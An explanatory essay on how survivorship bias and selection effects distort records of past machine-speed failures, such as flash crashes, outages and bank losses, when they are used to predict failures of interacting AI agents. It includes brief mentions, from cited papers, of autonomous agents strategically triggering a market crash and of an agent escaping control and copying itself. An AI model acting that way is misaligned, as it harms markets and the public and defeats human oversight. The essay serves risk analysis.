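# Survivorship and observation selection in the record of bounded technological failures

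## The argument from past glitches to a limit on future failures

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a selection as typical of all cases. An observation selection effect is a related limit on evidence that arises because someone must exist to observe it. Both can mislead people who judge a technology by its past accidents, especially when every recorded accident was minor. For example, a flash crash is a steep fall in market prices that automated trading accelerates and that reverses within minutes. Normal business has so far resumed after each one, which can tempt people to infer that later failures of automated systems, including failures among interacting AI agents, will also stay small.

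The best-known flash crash hit US markets on 6 May 2010. The figures here come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary. Share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close when, shortly after 2:40 p.m., they dropped a further 5–6% within minutes. By about 3:00 p.m. most securities had returned to sensible prices, and the indices closed about 3% down. In those twenty minutes more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled all of those trades after the close.

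How the fall stopped matters here as much as its size. A mutual fund group had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade huge numbers of contracts but hold few for long, bought the first batch and then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their morning level. Then, at 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The market-wide circuit breakers, which would have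 stopped trading everywhere, never triggered.

### The premises, and what they might prove

This event was a machine-speed failure, meaning that interacting automated systems failed faster than people could intervene. It was also a bounded failure, because the damage stopped well short of catastrophe, which here means a failure from which civilization does not recover.

1. Automated systems have failed many times at machine speed.
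2. Every one of those failures stayed bounded.
3. Future failures of interacting AI agents will be of the same kind.
4. So they will probably stay bounded.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below defends it in this form. The Conversation's *if reforms aren't ramped up, the next one could spell global disaster* (2019) comes close. It says of flash crashes that "So far, they have passed quickly and normal business has resumed", but then warns that the pattern may not last.

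The conclusion that failures will "probably stay bounded" is also vaguer than it looks. It may mean that catastrophes are infrequent, which is a claim about a rate. The evidence for it is a long period in which catastrophes could have happened but none did. A low rate is less reassuring as use grows, because more use brings more failures. If, for illustration, one machine-speed failure in 10,000 ended in catastrophe, ten such failures a year would lead to a catastrophe about once every thousand years on average, while 10,000 a year would lead to about one catastrophe a year.

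The claim may instead be that severity has a light tail, meaning that the probability of a failure falls very quickly as its severity increases. Supporting this requires measured severities, with enough large failures to estimate how quickly the probability falls. A thousand tiny glitches of unrecorded severity would help in estimating how often failures happen, but would help little in estimating the tail.

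The boldest version of the argument is that severity has a hard ceiling. A list of past failures cannot establish this, because the largest failure so far shows only that any ceiling is at least that high. The evidence has to be a mechanism that stops the damage at a known point and would continue to do so. Two candidates from the 2010 crash are the five-second halt and the cancelled trades, but both are specific to exchanges. A blackout cannot be cancelled afterwards as a trade can, so a ceiling on trading losses does not carry over to a power grid just because software runs both. The ceiling would also have to be low enough to rule out a catastrophe.

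### Warnings and reassurances

Writers on AI agents mostly use the 2010 flash crash as a warning. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) present it as one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop among autonomous agents, in which each program's actions change the conditions that the others respond to. They cite later research finding that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. They see speed as the distinguishing feature of a flash crash. Competition pushes firms towards agents that act much faster than their overseers, so Hammond and colleagues think that more fast-moving agents may bring more instability. They also worry that if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, those agents may all move at once. Their proposed remedies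 include enforced pauses like the one in 2010.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study and also suggests that autonomous agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such a moment, or might even trigger one strategically. This is conjecture because, as the paper acknowledges, the case involved no such agents.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* makes the widest extrapolation. The article was published in late 2025 on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, but it discusses his work in the third person and does not appear to be his. It opens with an invented cascade in July 2028, in which a minor bug at an internet provider sets off agents at cloud companies, then at power utilities, then in the trading accounts of millions of private investors. Each agent does what its owner wanted. The author asks readers to picture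 a flash crash that could spread through every networked system in the world. Hundreds of people die in the story and trillions of dollars vanish, but engineers restore some order after a shutdown of all markets. Even this scenario is therefore a survivable disaster (vast harm, with people left to record it) rather than a catastrophe in the sense above.

Trade journalists draw a more modest lesson. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) recalls that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds. One interviewee complains that selling led to more selling and that nothing was in place to stop it. The futures exchange did have a mechanism to stop trading, as the five-second halt shows. The complaint is fairer for single shares, because regulators did not approve a five-minute pause across US markets for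 any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes until 10 June, five weeks after the crash.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most optimistic work in this group. It cites the crash to show that institutions respond to failures, since new curbs on trading followed, rather than to show that failures stay bounded. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they expect organisations to give a system major roles only after it performs reliably in minor ones, and to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves in those minor roles. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about accidents. A company might be so large that its failure destroys civilization, or an agent might escape control and copy itself, though they class this second danger as misalignment and think it speculative.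 The essay does not cover military AI.

Regulators can respond to a failure only if they survive it. The 2010 repair therefore shows how people learn from bounded failures, but it is not evidence that failures are bounded. The argument about minor roles is better because it gives a reason to expect problems to appear early and on a small scale. How far it applies depends on whether agents that behave well individually also behave well in large numbers, which Hammond and colleagues doubt.

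Nearly all the warnings are directed at the same premise, that future failures will resemble past ones. The Conversation, for example, points out that flash crashes until then had happened during a fairly calm bull market. Few of these writers ask whether the record of past failures is itself a fair sample, which takes a little probability theory to answer.

### From a list of failures to a probability

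A reference class is the set of cases used to compute a frequency, which is then applied to a new case. For a fleet of trading agents, the class might be flash crashes in share futures, all software outages, or all financial crises, and each would give a different answer. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used different classes to estimate whether artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction by 2070, and got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it makes a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that no suitable class exists and that such estimates should not guide policy. If they are right, the reassuring argument fails along with the alarming ones, because its third premise is a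 choice of reference class.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for failure. If two exchanges have each had two crashes, but the first has traded for 250 days and the second for 2,500, the first has ten times the crash rate. Exposure is harder to count for agents. A thousand agents running together for an hour and one agent running alone for a thousand hours both total 1,000 agent-hours, but only the agents running together can trigger failures in one another.

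Severity is the size of the damage on a stated scale, so it depends on the scale chosen. At its lowest point, the 2010 crash had taken the indices roughly 10% below the previous close, but by the end of the day the loss was about 3%. Hammond and colleagues put the loss at approximately $1 trillion in 15 minutes, which counts losses at the low point, most of which had disappeared by 3:00 p.m. Anyone who compares the crash with other failures has to use the same measure throughout.

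The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

Suppose hypothesis A gives each machine-speed failure a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and hypothesis B gives it a 1 in 100 chance. Suppose also that the record holds 50 independent failures, all bounded. The probability of such a record is 0.9999^50, or about 0.995, under A and 0.99^50, or about 0.605, under B. The ratio is 1.64, so a person who began at even odds between A and B should now give A a probability of 62%. This shift is real but small, even though B makes each failure a hundred times as dangerous, because both hypotheses make 50 bounded failures more likely than not.

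For severities the standard model of a heavy tail, in which very large events are rare but not negligible, is the power law:

P(X > x) = (x / xmin)^(−α), for x at or above xmin

X is the severity of a failure, xmin is the smallest severity that the model covers, and α (alpha) is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the probability falls as severity increases. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two power laws with an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, and with a power law cut off at a maximum severity. At ten times xmin, the exponential distribution gives the same probability as the first power law.

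| Chance that a failure exceeds | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 2 | Exponential | Power law, α = 1, ceiling at 50 × xmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × xmin | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| 100 × xmin | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | none |
| 1,000 × xmin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10^111 | none |

Heavy-tailed, light-tailed and capped distributions look nearly the same for small failures but differ on the larger failures that matter. A record of only small failures therefore gives little evidence about which distribution is correct.

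### Where evidence drops out

Both calculations assume that the list of failures would include a catastrophe if one had happened, and that large and small failures were equally likely to be listed. Several things that happen between an event and an estimate can make these assumptions false.

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and where one failure ends and the next begins. Someone then has to notice the failure, report it and think it worth studying. The reporting filter is the chance that a failure of a given severity gets through these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such filter in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they observe that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports and so inherits the biases of news selection. People must also survive to record the failure. The disputed idea of an anthropic shadow refers to the set of past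 histories that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. The failures that do reach the record cover a limited exposure and include few large cases, so rates and tail exponents computed from them are imprecise. Finally, whoever uses the estimates applies them to systems that were never in the record.

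## How the choice of cases decides what the record shows

Sterling fell sharply twice in 2016. In June, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, it fell and stayed down. On 7 October it dropped 9% within minutes, from about $1.26 to about $1.14 according to BusinessWorld's *Bump in the night*, and then regained most of the loss. Currency traders call the October fall a flash crash. David Clark, chairman of a trade association for brokers, says in Euromoney's *Pragma attempts to shed light on the mysteries of the FX flash* that people did not see the June fall as one. He reasons that a flash crash starts with a technical problem, whereas the June fall was a response to news. Many definitions include a test for recovery, because the cause of a fall can stay in dispute for years but anyone can check a price chart to see whether the price came back. A list compiled with such a test contains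 only falls that reversed.

### Recovery as part of the definition

*How do participants behave during Flash events* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines flash events as fast, extreme price movements that recover in a few minutes. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019), a preliminary draft, also defines them as at least partly self-correcting. It describes the FCA researchers' numerical test. The price had to move by at least 1%, and by more than three times its average variation over the previous 20 trading days. Trading had to be unusually heavy, and at least half of the move had to reverse within 30 minutes. Forty events in UK shares between January 2014 and June 2015 passed this test.

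Pragma, a firm that sells trading technology, proposed a stricter rule for currencies. Volatility has to reach 13 times its normal level, the price has to move at twice its usual speed, and 70% of the move has to reverse. If a currency falls from 100 to 90, it must climb back to at least 97 to count. A fall that recovers only to 96 is left out, and so is one that never recovers.

Pragma's rule admits a sharp fall only if the price later reversed. News tends to move prices permanently, so the rule helps researchers who study sudden gaps in trading keep news out of their sample. But it is useless for judging how bad a failure can get. For example, the cases that pass can't help distinguish a hypothesis that 99% of sharp falls reverse from one that only half do. The probability that all of these cases reversed is 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the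 hypotheses don't change. To learn what share of sharp falls reverse, researchers have to collect the falls regardless of what the price did next, and then follow each one.

People can also lose money even when prices recover. In May 2010 the exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so a person who sold at half price still took the loss.

### Sharp moves counted without a recovery test

In 2010 Nanex, a market-data firm, published a rule that doesn't require the price to recover. As later researchers apply it, a share's price has to move at least ten times in the same direction, up or down, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The run ends when the price first moves the other way, even by one cent.

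In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues applied this rule to US share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 events, or about 15 per trading day. Upward spikes were about as common as crashes. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds outnumbered those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds by about ten to one.

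Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the sizes of these events followed a power law. They began with the longest events and lowered the minimum duration step by step. The power law fitted very well among events that lasted more than a second (the p-value was near 1, where a value near 0 would count against the power law). The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and they concluded that machines alone set the price at shorter durations. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), keeps the idea of an all-machine phase.

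Their explanation is a model in which N traders, human or automated, each look at the last m price movements and pick the strategy that has recently worked best. The model contains 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Everything turns on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders act alike. When it is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together. For example, 100 traders who look at nine past movements have 1,024 strategies between them. If they have time to look at only three, they have 16 strategies, or about six traders to each. The typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, N, in the crowded market and roughly with the square root of N in the diverse one. Four times as many traders would therefore make swings four times as large in the crowded market and about twice as large in the diverse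 one.

The model is simple, as Johnson and colleagues admit, and it leaves out much of how real markets work, but two of its consequences bear on the reassuring argument. If events below and above one second follow different distributions, nobody can use the slower ones to estimate the tail risk of the faster ones. And a price in the model rebounds after a crash only if the traders' strategies have also built up a strong tendency towards repeated rises. Otherwise the price stays down, so the mechanism that caused the crash does not automatically produce a recovery.

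Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, doubt that machines are mainly responsible. They applied the Nanex rule to companies in the S&P 500 that traded throughout 2007 and 2008, and found 5,529 events. In nearly 60% of them, a single large order moved the best available price by 0.5% or more. In over 40%, one order moved it far enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person can place one large order, so most of these events need not have involved algorithms reacting to one another. The evidence is weaker because the data recorded times only to the nearest second, and Braun and colleagues had to space the trades evenly within each second. But if they are right, the rule identifies a pattern in prices, and many of the cases on the Nanex list are not machine-speed failures.

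Since the rule does not require recovery, Braun and colleagues could measure how often prices recovered. They followed each price for 100 trades after the event. Fewer than 40% recovered in full, which seems to have meant regaining at least 80% of the move. About 30% regained less than a fifth of it. About a quarter of the events had almost reversed after a single trade.

If Braun and colleagues had kept only the events that recovered by 80% within 100 trades, their sample would have contained at most about 2,200 events, all of them quick recoveries, and left out the other 3,300. The figures show that quick recovery is far from universal among sharp moves. The 3,300 events were not necessarily harmful, however. A hundred trades in a busy share can take seconds, so some prices may have recovered later, and others may have stayed at the new level because it was correct.

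Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the exercise for 100 heavily traded shares in each of two later years, with 81 shares in common. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Again, most prices stayed near their extreme immediately after the event. Raising the time limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds added less than 12% to either count, so the counts depend little on the exact limit. Henrichs and colleagues think the usual cause is a momentary shortage of waiting orders after traders, high-frequency or otherwise, cancel theirs.

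Much of the apparent tripling between 2014 and 2021 came from one day. On 28 January 2021 there were 492 events, and 444 of them were in American Airlines shares. They happened during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on a falling price were rushing to buy as it rose. Without those 444 events, the 2021 total would be 1,017.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the 444 events count as 444 cases or one. Under the two earlier hypotheses, either 1 failure in 10,000 or 1 in 100 becomes a catastrophe. If the 444 events were independent, their harmlessness would favour the safer hypothesis by about 83 to 1. If they were a single episode, the ratio would be only 1.01 to 1. The events occurred in the same share, on the same day, during the same squeeze, so they are plainly not independent, and the lower figure is much nearer the truth.

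### Counts from four to 29,424

The time limit in the Nanex rule also selects cases by outcome, since a crash that lasts ten minutes is too long to qualify as a single event. In *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017) make a similar exclusion explicitly, leaving out any fast fall that is part of a larger decline and does not end with an uptick. These exclusions make sense for studying very brief events, but they can remove a small failure from the list of small failures when it grows into a big one.

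Levine and colleagues give a separate, much shorter list of five major flash crashes in US markets. Shares crashed on 6 May 2010, 23 April 2013 and 24 August 2015; Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014; and the dollar on 18 March 2015. They also report that about a dozen mini flash crashes were happening in US shares every day.

Steven Englander, a currency strategist at Citigroup, used a stricter rule. According to InvestmentNews' *Flash crashes make headlines but have little economic impact*, he required swings of more than 4% in both the dollar-yen exchange rate and the S&P 500, and of at least 6% in the ten-year Treasury yield. He cited four recent examples and concluded that they had mattered little to the real economy. But four is a small sample. If one such day in five did serious economic damage, four in a row would still be harmless 41% of the time.

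Desagre and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they applied different rules to the same shares. They took 74 US shares that had at least one Nanex event in 2008, 2009 or one week of February 2010. The Nanex rule gave 510 events. They then counted the largest 0.1% of each share's price changes over fixed intervals of 1.5 seconds, which gave 29,424. The second count depends on the number of intervals, not on how turbulent the market was. The data contained about 29.4 million intervals, and 0.1% of that is about 29,400.

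| Rule | Recovery required? | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's three simultaneous swings | No | 4 |
| Major US crashes named by Levine and colleagues | No stated rule | 5 from 2010 to 2015 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, UK shares | Yes, at least 50% | 40 in 18 months |
| Pragma, currencies | Yes, 70% | Dozens a year in 2015–2016 |
| Nanex rule, 74 US shares, Desagre and colleagues | No | 510 |
| Largest 0.1% of moves, same 74 shares | No | 29,424 |
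| Nanex rule, S&P 500 shares, Braun and colleagues | No | 5,529 in two years |
| Nanex rule, US shares, Johnson and colleagues | No | 18,520 in about five years |

People in the industry disagree about what should count as a flash crash. Pragma told Euromoney that dozens of cases a year make a usable statistic, whereas a handful would be anecdote. Critics in the same article reply that a definition loose enough to produce that many cases trivialises the idea and makes a flash crash hard to tell from ordinary volatility. Both points are fair, because a looser definition enlarges the sample by adding events that could never have done much damage.

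Small events may not be miniature versions of large ones, so they may be a poor substitute for them in the record. In *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, Turiel and Aste (2022) grouped one-minute price jumps in 300 Nasdaq shares from 2017 to 2020 by how many shares jumped at once. Jumps that involved fewer than about five shares mostly hit thinly traded companies. Larger ones often involved the most heavily traded, such as Apple and Microsoft, which rarely jumped alone. A share's ranking in the small events was a poor guide to its ranking in the large ones. We may therefore learn very little about a market-wide crash from thousands of harmless jumps in obscure shares.

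Levine and colleagues found a possible link between small and large crashes. In the three minutes before the Treasury bond crash of October 2014, there were 2.6 times as many mini flash crashes in US shares as in any other three-minute window of the previous ten weekdays. They argue that the small crashes both predicted the large one and contributed to it. This is one case, and a common cause could have produced both. But if Levine and colleagues are right, the small crashes were part of how a large failure began, and it would be odd to count them as separate evidence that failures stay small.

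The rule used to define a flash crash may even affect who appears to have caused it. Desagre and colleagues cite a study that found high-frequency traders set off about 70% of 65 flash crashes in French shares. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, a 2025 paper that defines events by sequences of price changes, finds no evidence that such traders start extreme price shocks, but does find that they make them worse. The studies used different data as well as different definitions, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to the rule alone.

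### From markets to machines to industry

These lists contain only market events. A failure in a fleet of AI agents that trades shares might belong on them, but a failure of agents that run a power grid or maintain software would not. The obvious remedy is to use a wider class of events.

A natural next step is to include automated failures of every kind. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes and disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. That August, faulty alarm software left grid operators in Ohio unaware that their power lines were failing. The failures then cascaded within minutes and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5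 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A rule that requires recovery within minutes would exclude all three failures, though each of them ended and ordinary life resumed.

The pattern of failures that pass quickly and let normal business resume does not hold in the widest class, all industrial technologies. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the city. The leak killed thousands of people, by some estimates more than 15,000, and injured hundreds of thousands. Survivors and their families lived with the effects for decades.

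Whether failures always stay bounded depends on what "bounded" means. If it means only that civilization survived, then Bhopal was bounded, but so was every failure in every history book, because nobody would have written the history of a failure that ended civilization. If it means that little lasting harm was done, the claim that failures always stay bounded is informative, but Bhopal is a counterexample. The claim is both informative and true only if we first restrict the cases to failures that ended well.

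A better defence of leaving Bhopal out is that a chemical plant has nothing to do with software. Bhopal was so deadly because the plant stored tonnes of poison next to a crowded city, which a trading program does not do. This is a good reason to leave Bhopal out when the question is about trading programs. It doesn't hold for an agent that controls a chemical plant, which would combine the speed of a flash crash with the hazard of Bhopal. Such an agent belongs to both classes, and the answer is very different depending on which class is used.

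### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a version from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. In the paper's example, a life insurer estimates the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year by looking at people like her. Nobody is like her in every respect, so the insurer has to choose which respects to match, and groups of the same age, weight or medical history will have different death rates. No finite amount of data can determine which group is the correct one.

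Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe faces some form of the reference class problem. This includes interpretations that treat probability as a degree of belief, as well as those that define it as a frequency. Someone who judges an outcome unlikely without counting cases has still compared the new thing with something.

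The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works tolerably well for Alice. For AI agents, the narrowest relevant class would be large groups of interacting agents with control over real equipment, and its record is too short for reliable statistics. Under Reichenbach's rule, the analyst must then use a broader class, which could be flash crashes, software outages or chemical plants, but the rule gives no way to choose among them.

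Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution that works when there are many predictions to check. Suppose one statistical model gives a group of sharp price falls an 80% chance of recovering, and another gives the same group 40%. An analyst can find the falls where the models disagree and count how many recovered. At least one of the models must be badly wrong about that group, and the count shows how to correct it. After enough repetitions, no two equally well-supported models will disagree about a large share of cases.

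Thousands of mini flash crashes happen each year, so this procedure could settle much about how prices behave after one. It cannot resolve a disagreement between two analysts about whether the first large failure of interacting agents will become a catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases to sort through. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge the same limit for individual predictions in general.

### Rules that do not look at the outcome

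Although no class of cases is uniquely correct, some ways of choosing one are clearly worse than others. The worst select cases by their outcome. An analyst can avoid this by setting a selection rule based only on what is known when a failure starts, then keeping every case that meets it.

One option is to select cases in which an alarm went off. FCA's *Catching a falling knife* examines price falls on the London Stock Exchange that tripped a circuit breaker. Some were sudden enough to count as small flash crashes, while others were slow and orderly. Because the breaker trips before anyone knows how the fall will end, the sample includes falls whether or not prices recovered. But every case had a working safeguard, so the sample cannot show what happens in a system without one.

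Selecting by the size and speed of the initial move avoids this problem. The New York Fed's *Anatomy of flash events* comes close to doing so. Its definition requires a move of at least five standard deviations, followed by either a shortage of willing traders or different prices on different exchanges. The paper describes recovery as typical but does not require it. Its list includes the Swiss franc on 15 January 2015, which moved by as much as 41% in 20 minutes after the central bank abandoned its limit on the currency's value against the euro. The franc did not return to the old limit in the following months, so a strict recovery test might well have excluded this move, the most violent on the list. The definition still depends partly on outcome, because it excludes a huge move that caused no disorder. The five-standard-deviation threshold also has no obvious equivalent for a blackout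 or a computer worm.

A rule based on mechanism works better across industries. It might admit any failure in which automated systems reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. That would include the 2010 flash crash and the cascading stage of the 2003 blackout, but not Bhopal. Of the rules considered here, this one best fits the argument about AI agents, because it selects for the feature that is supposed to make flash crashes relevant to them. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to work out what caused each failure. Experts can disagree about the cause even when they have records of the trades, as Johnson and colleagues and Braun and colleagues did. Failures that spread in the same way can also have different stakes, as when one spreads through share prices and another through hospital equipment.

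The soundest approach would start from systems instead of failures. Before anything went wrong, an analyst would list every deployment of a stated kind, such as all groups of ten or more agents with authority to spend money or operate machinery. The analyst would then record what happened to each over a fixed period, including those where nothing went wrong. This would show how many deployments could have failed and over how long, which lists of accidents leave out, and no case could enter or leave because of how it ended. The method is slow, depends on operators' willingness to share their records, and has few cases to start with when the technology is new.

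## Which failures get reported and studied

Hardly anyone lists deployments before something goes wrong. Most lists of failures begin with cases that reached a newspaper, a court or a regulator. Before a failure can affect an estimate, someone has to notice it, the organisation that owns the system has to disclose it or fail to keep it quiet, a database or regulator has to record it, and researchers have to choose to study it.

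Suppose a company's purchasing agents (AI programs that buy supplies) start bidding against one another and overpay by $40,000 in an hour. The accounts department may blame a bad month. If someone finds the cause, the company has little reason to tell outsiders. If the agents overpay by $400 million, the accountants will notice, shareholders will ask where the money went, journalists will report it, and academics may still be publishing papers about it ten years later.

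| Gate | What gets through most easily | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sudden, expensive failures with an obvious victim | Small losses and slow harms |
| Disclosure | Losses too big to hide, or that the law makes the owner report | Small losses, and large ones that end in a confidential settlement |
| Recording | Alarming stories about well-known companies | Routine failures, and those that the English-language press ignores |
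| Study | Famous events with good data | Obscure events, and firms that went under |

More severe failures are generally more likely to be reported and studied. Severity has a less clear effect on whether the owner discloses a failure, because a larger loss gives the owner a stronger motive to hide it but also makes it harder to hide.

### How the gates change the apparent tail

Take a power law with tail exponent α. The number of failures close to severity x is then proportional to x^(−α−1). Suppose that the reporting filter, the chance that a failure of severity x enters the record, grows in proportion to x^b. Multiplying the two gives the number of recorded failures close to severity x:

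x^(−α−1) × x^b = x^(−(α−b)−1)

This is a power law again, but its exponent is α − b. Anyone who fits a power law to the record will therefore find α − b and may take it for α. (The formula needs b to be smaller than α.)

For example, if α is 1.5 and b is 0.5, a failure 100 times as severe as another is 10 times as likely to enter the record. The recorded severities then have an exponent of 1.0, so their tail is heavier than the true one.

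| Chance that a failure exceeds | Among all failures | Among recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × xmin | 1 in 32 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 × xmin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 × xmin | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 100,000 failures happen and the smallest have a 1% chance of entering the record, the record will hold about 1,500 failures, including about 15 of the 100 that exceeded 100 times xmin. The share of failures this large will be ten times higher in the record than in reality, even though the record omits about 85 of them.

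The probability that a failure enters the record rises with the failure's size only until it reaches 1, which in this example happens at 10,000 times xmin. Above that point the record contains every failure and shows the true exponent again, provided that nothing hides the very worst cases.

If severe failures are less likely to enter the record than mild ones, b is negative and the tail looks lighter than it is. With b at −0.5, the true exponent of 1.5 appears as 2.0, and 1 in 10,000 recorded failures exceeds 100 times xmin, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all failures. If failures above a certain size occur but never enter the record, failure size appears to have a maximum.

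The chances of passing the gates multiply, so their exponents add. If noticing contributes 0.3, disclosure −0.3, recording 0.4 and study 0.1, the total is 0.5, and the record makes the tail look too heavy even though owners hide their worst failures more than their mild ones. If disclosure contributes −1.3 instead, the total is −0.5 and the tail looks too light. The direction of the error therefore depends on the relative strengths of the gates, which no general argument can settle in advance.

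### A measured filter in bank losses

Banks have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have. Operational losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A rogue trader, for example, cost Allfirst Financial $691 million. By the early 2000s, two commercial vendors were collecting records of operational losses above $1 million from news reports, court papers and company filings. De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, tried to work out what the vendors had missed.

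A bank's loss may be missing from a vendor's database for several reasons. The bank may have considered it immaterial or settled it confidentially. The press may have thought it too dull to report, or the vendor may have missed the article. Sometimes the loss was removed during data cleaning because the only figure was a rough estimate.

They assumed that losses above $1 million follow a power law and that the chance of a loss becoming public rises with its size along an S-shaped curve. They then looked for the power law and the curve that together best fit the US losses in each database.

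| | OpRisk Analytics | OpVantage |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of recorded losses | $302 million | $388 million |
| 99th percentile after correction | $19 million | $21 million |
| Loss with an even chance of entering the database | $86 million | $86 million |
| Corrected tail exponent α | about 1.56 | about 1.52 |

In the databases, the 99th percentile of large losses is $300 million or more, but after correction it is about $20 million. A bank loss of $86 million has only an even chance of appearing in either database.

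The raw figures roughly match what the arithmetic above predicts. In the OpRisk data, the median loss was $6 million, the 75th percentile $17 million, the 95th $88 million and the 99th $302 million. A pure power law would give the same exponent between any two percentiles, but here the exponent rises from about 0.7 to 1.0 to 1.3 between successive pairs, approaching the corrected 1.56 as losses become too large to go unreported. A distribution with a lighter tail than a power law would produce a similar rise even if every loss were reported, so the correction depends on the assumption that the underlying losses follow a power law.

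The method also depends on larger losses always being more likely to become public. If banks were good at hiding their largest losses, the estimated tail would be too light. The data show no strong sign of this. The largest recorded loss in the OpRisk database was about $3 billion, well above the $1.8 billion that the fitted model predicted.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues simulated a bank with 60 losses a year of more than $1 million each and calculated the capital needed to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. The bank needed $600 million with α at about 1.8 and $4 billion with α at about 1.3. A reporting filter with b at 0.5 lowers the apparent α by about the same amount. A bank that used the public databases without correcting for this filter would therefore hold far too much capital, and anyone who used them to judge the danger of bank failures would greatly overestimate it.

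In the bank data, as in records of AI failures, differences in severity are hard to separate from differences in reporting. In the OpRisk database, the 95th percentile loss was $334 million for trading and $52 million for retail banking. Trading losses may be larger, or they may have to be larger before anyone outside the bank hears of them. The statistical tests could not rule out either explanation.

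Second, "business disruption and system failures", the category closest to a machine-speed failure, made up only 0.2% of US losses in one database and 0.4% in the other. Such losses may be rare, but de Fontnouvelle and colleagues acknowledge that banks may seldom disclose them, disclose them without a figure, or file them under another heading. The 0.2% figure is therefore poor evidence that automated systems seldom fail.

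Both vendors read the same kinds of news reports and filings, so their databases would tend to miss the same losses. The two databases' medians and 75th percentiles match to the nearest million, but this is only weak evidence that either database is complete.

### What AI companies disclose

AI incidents are harder to compare than bank losses, which are measured in dollars, because they involve many kinds of harm. The organisations that know most about these incidents also publish very little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges three public collections into a list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Two of the collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, have human editors and together supplied 2,872 incidents. The third, a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), groups news reports and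 supplied the other 6,129. The companies that provided or deployed the systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

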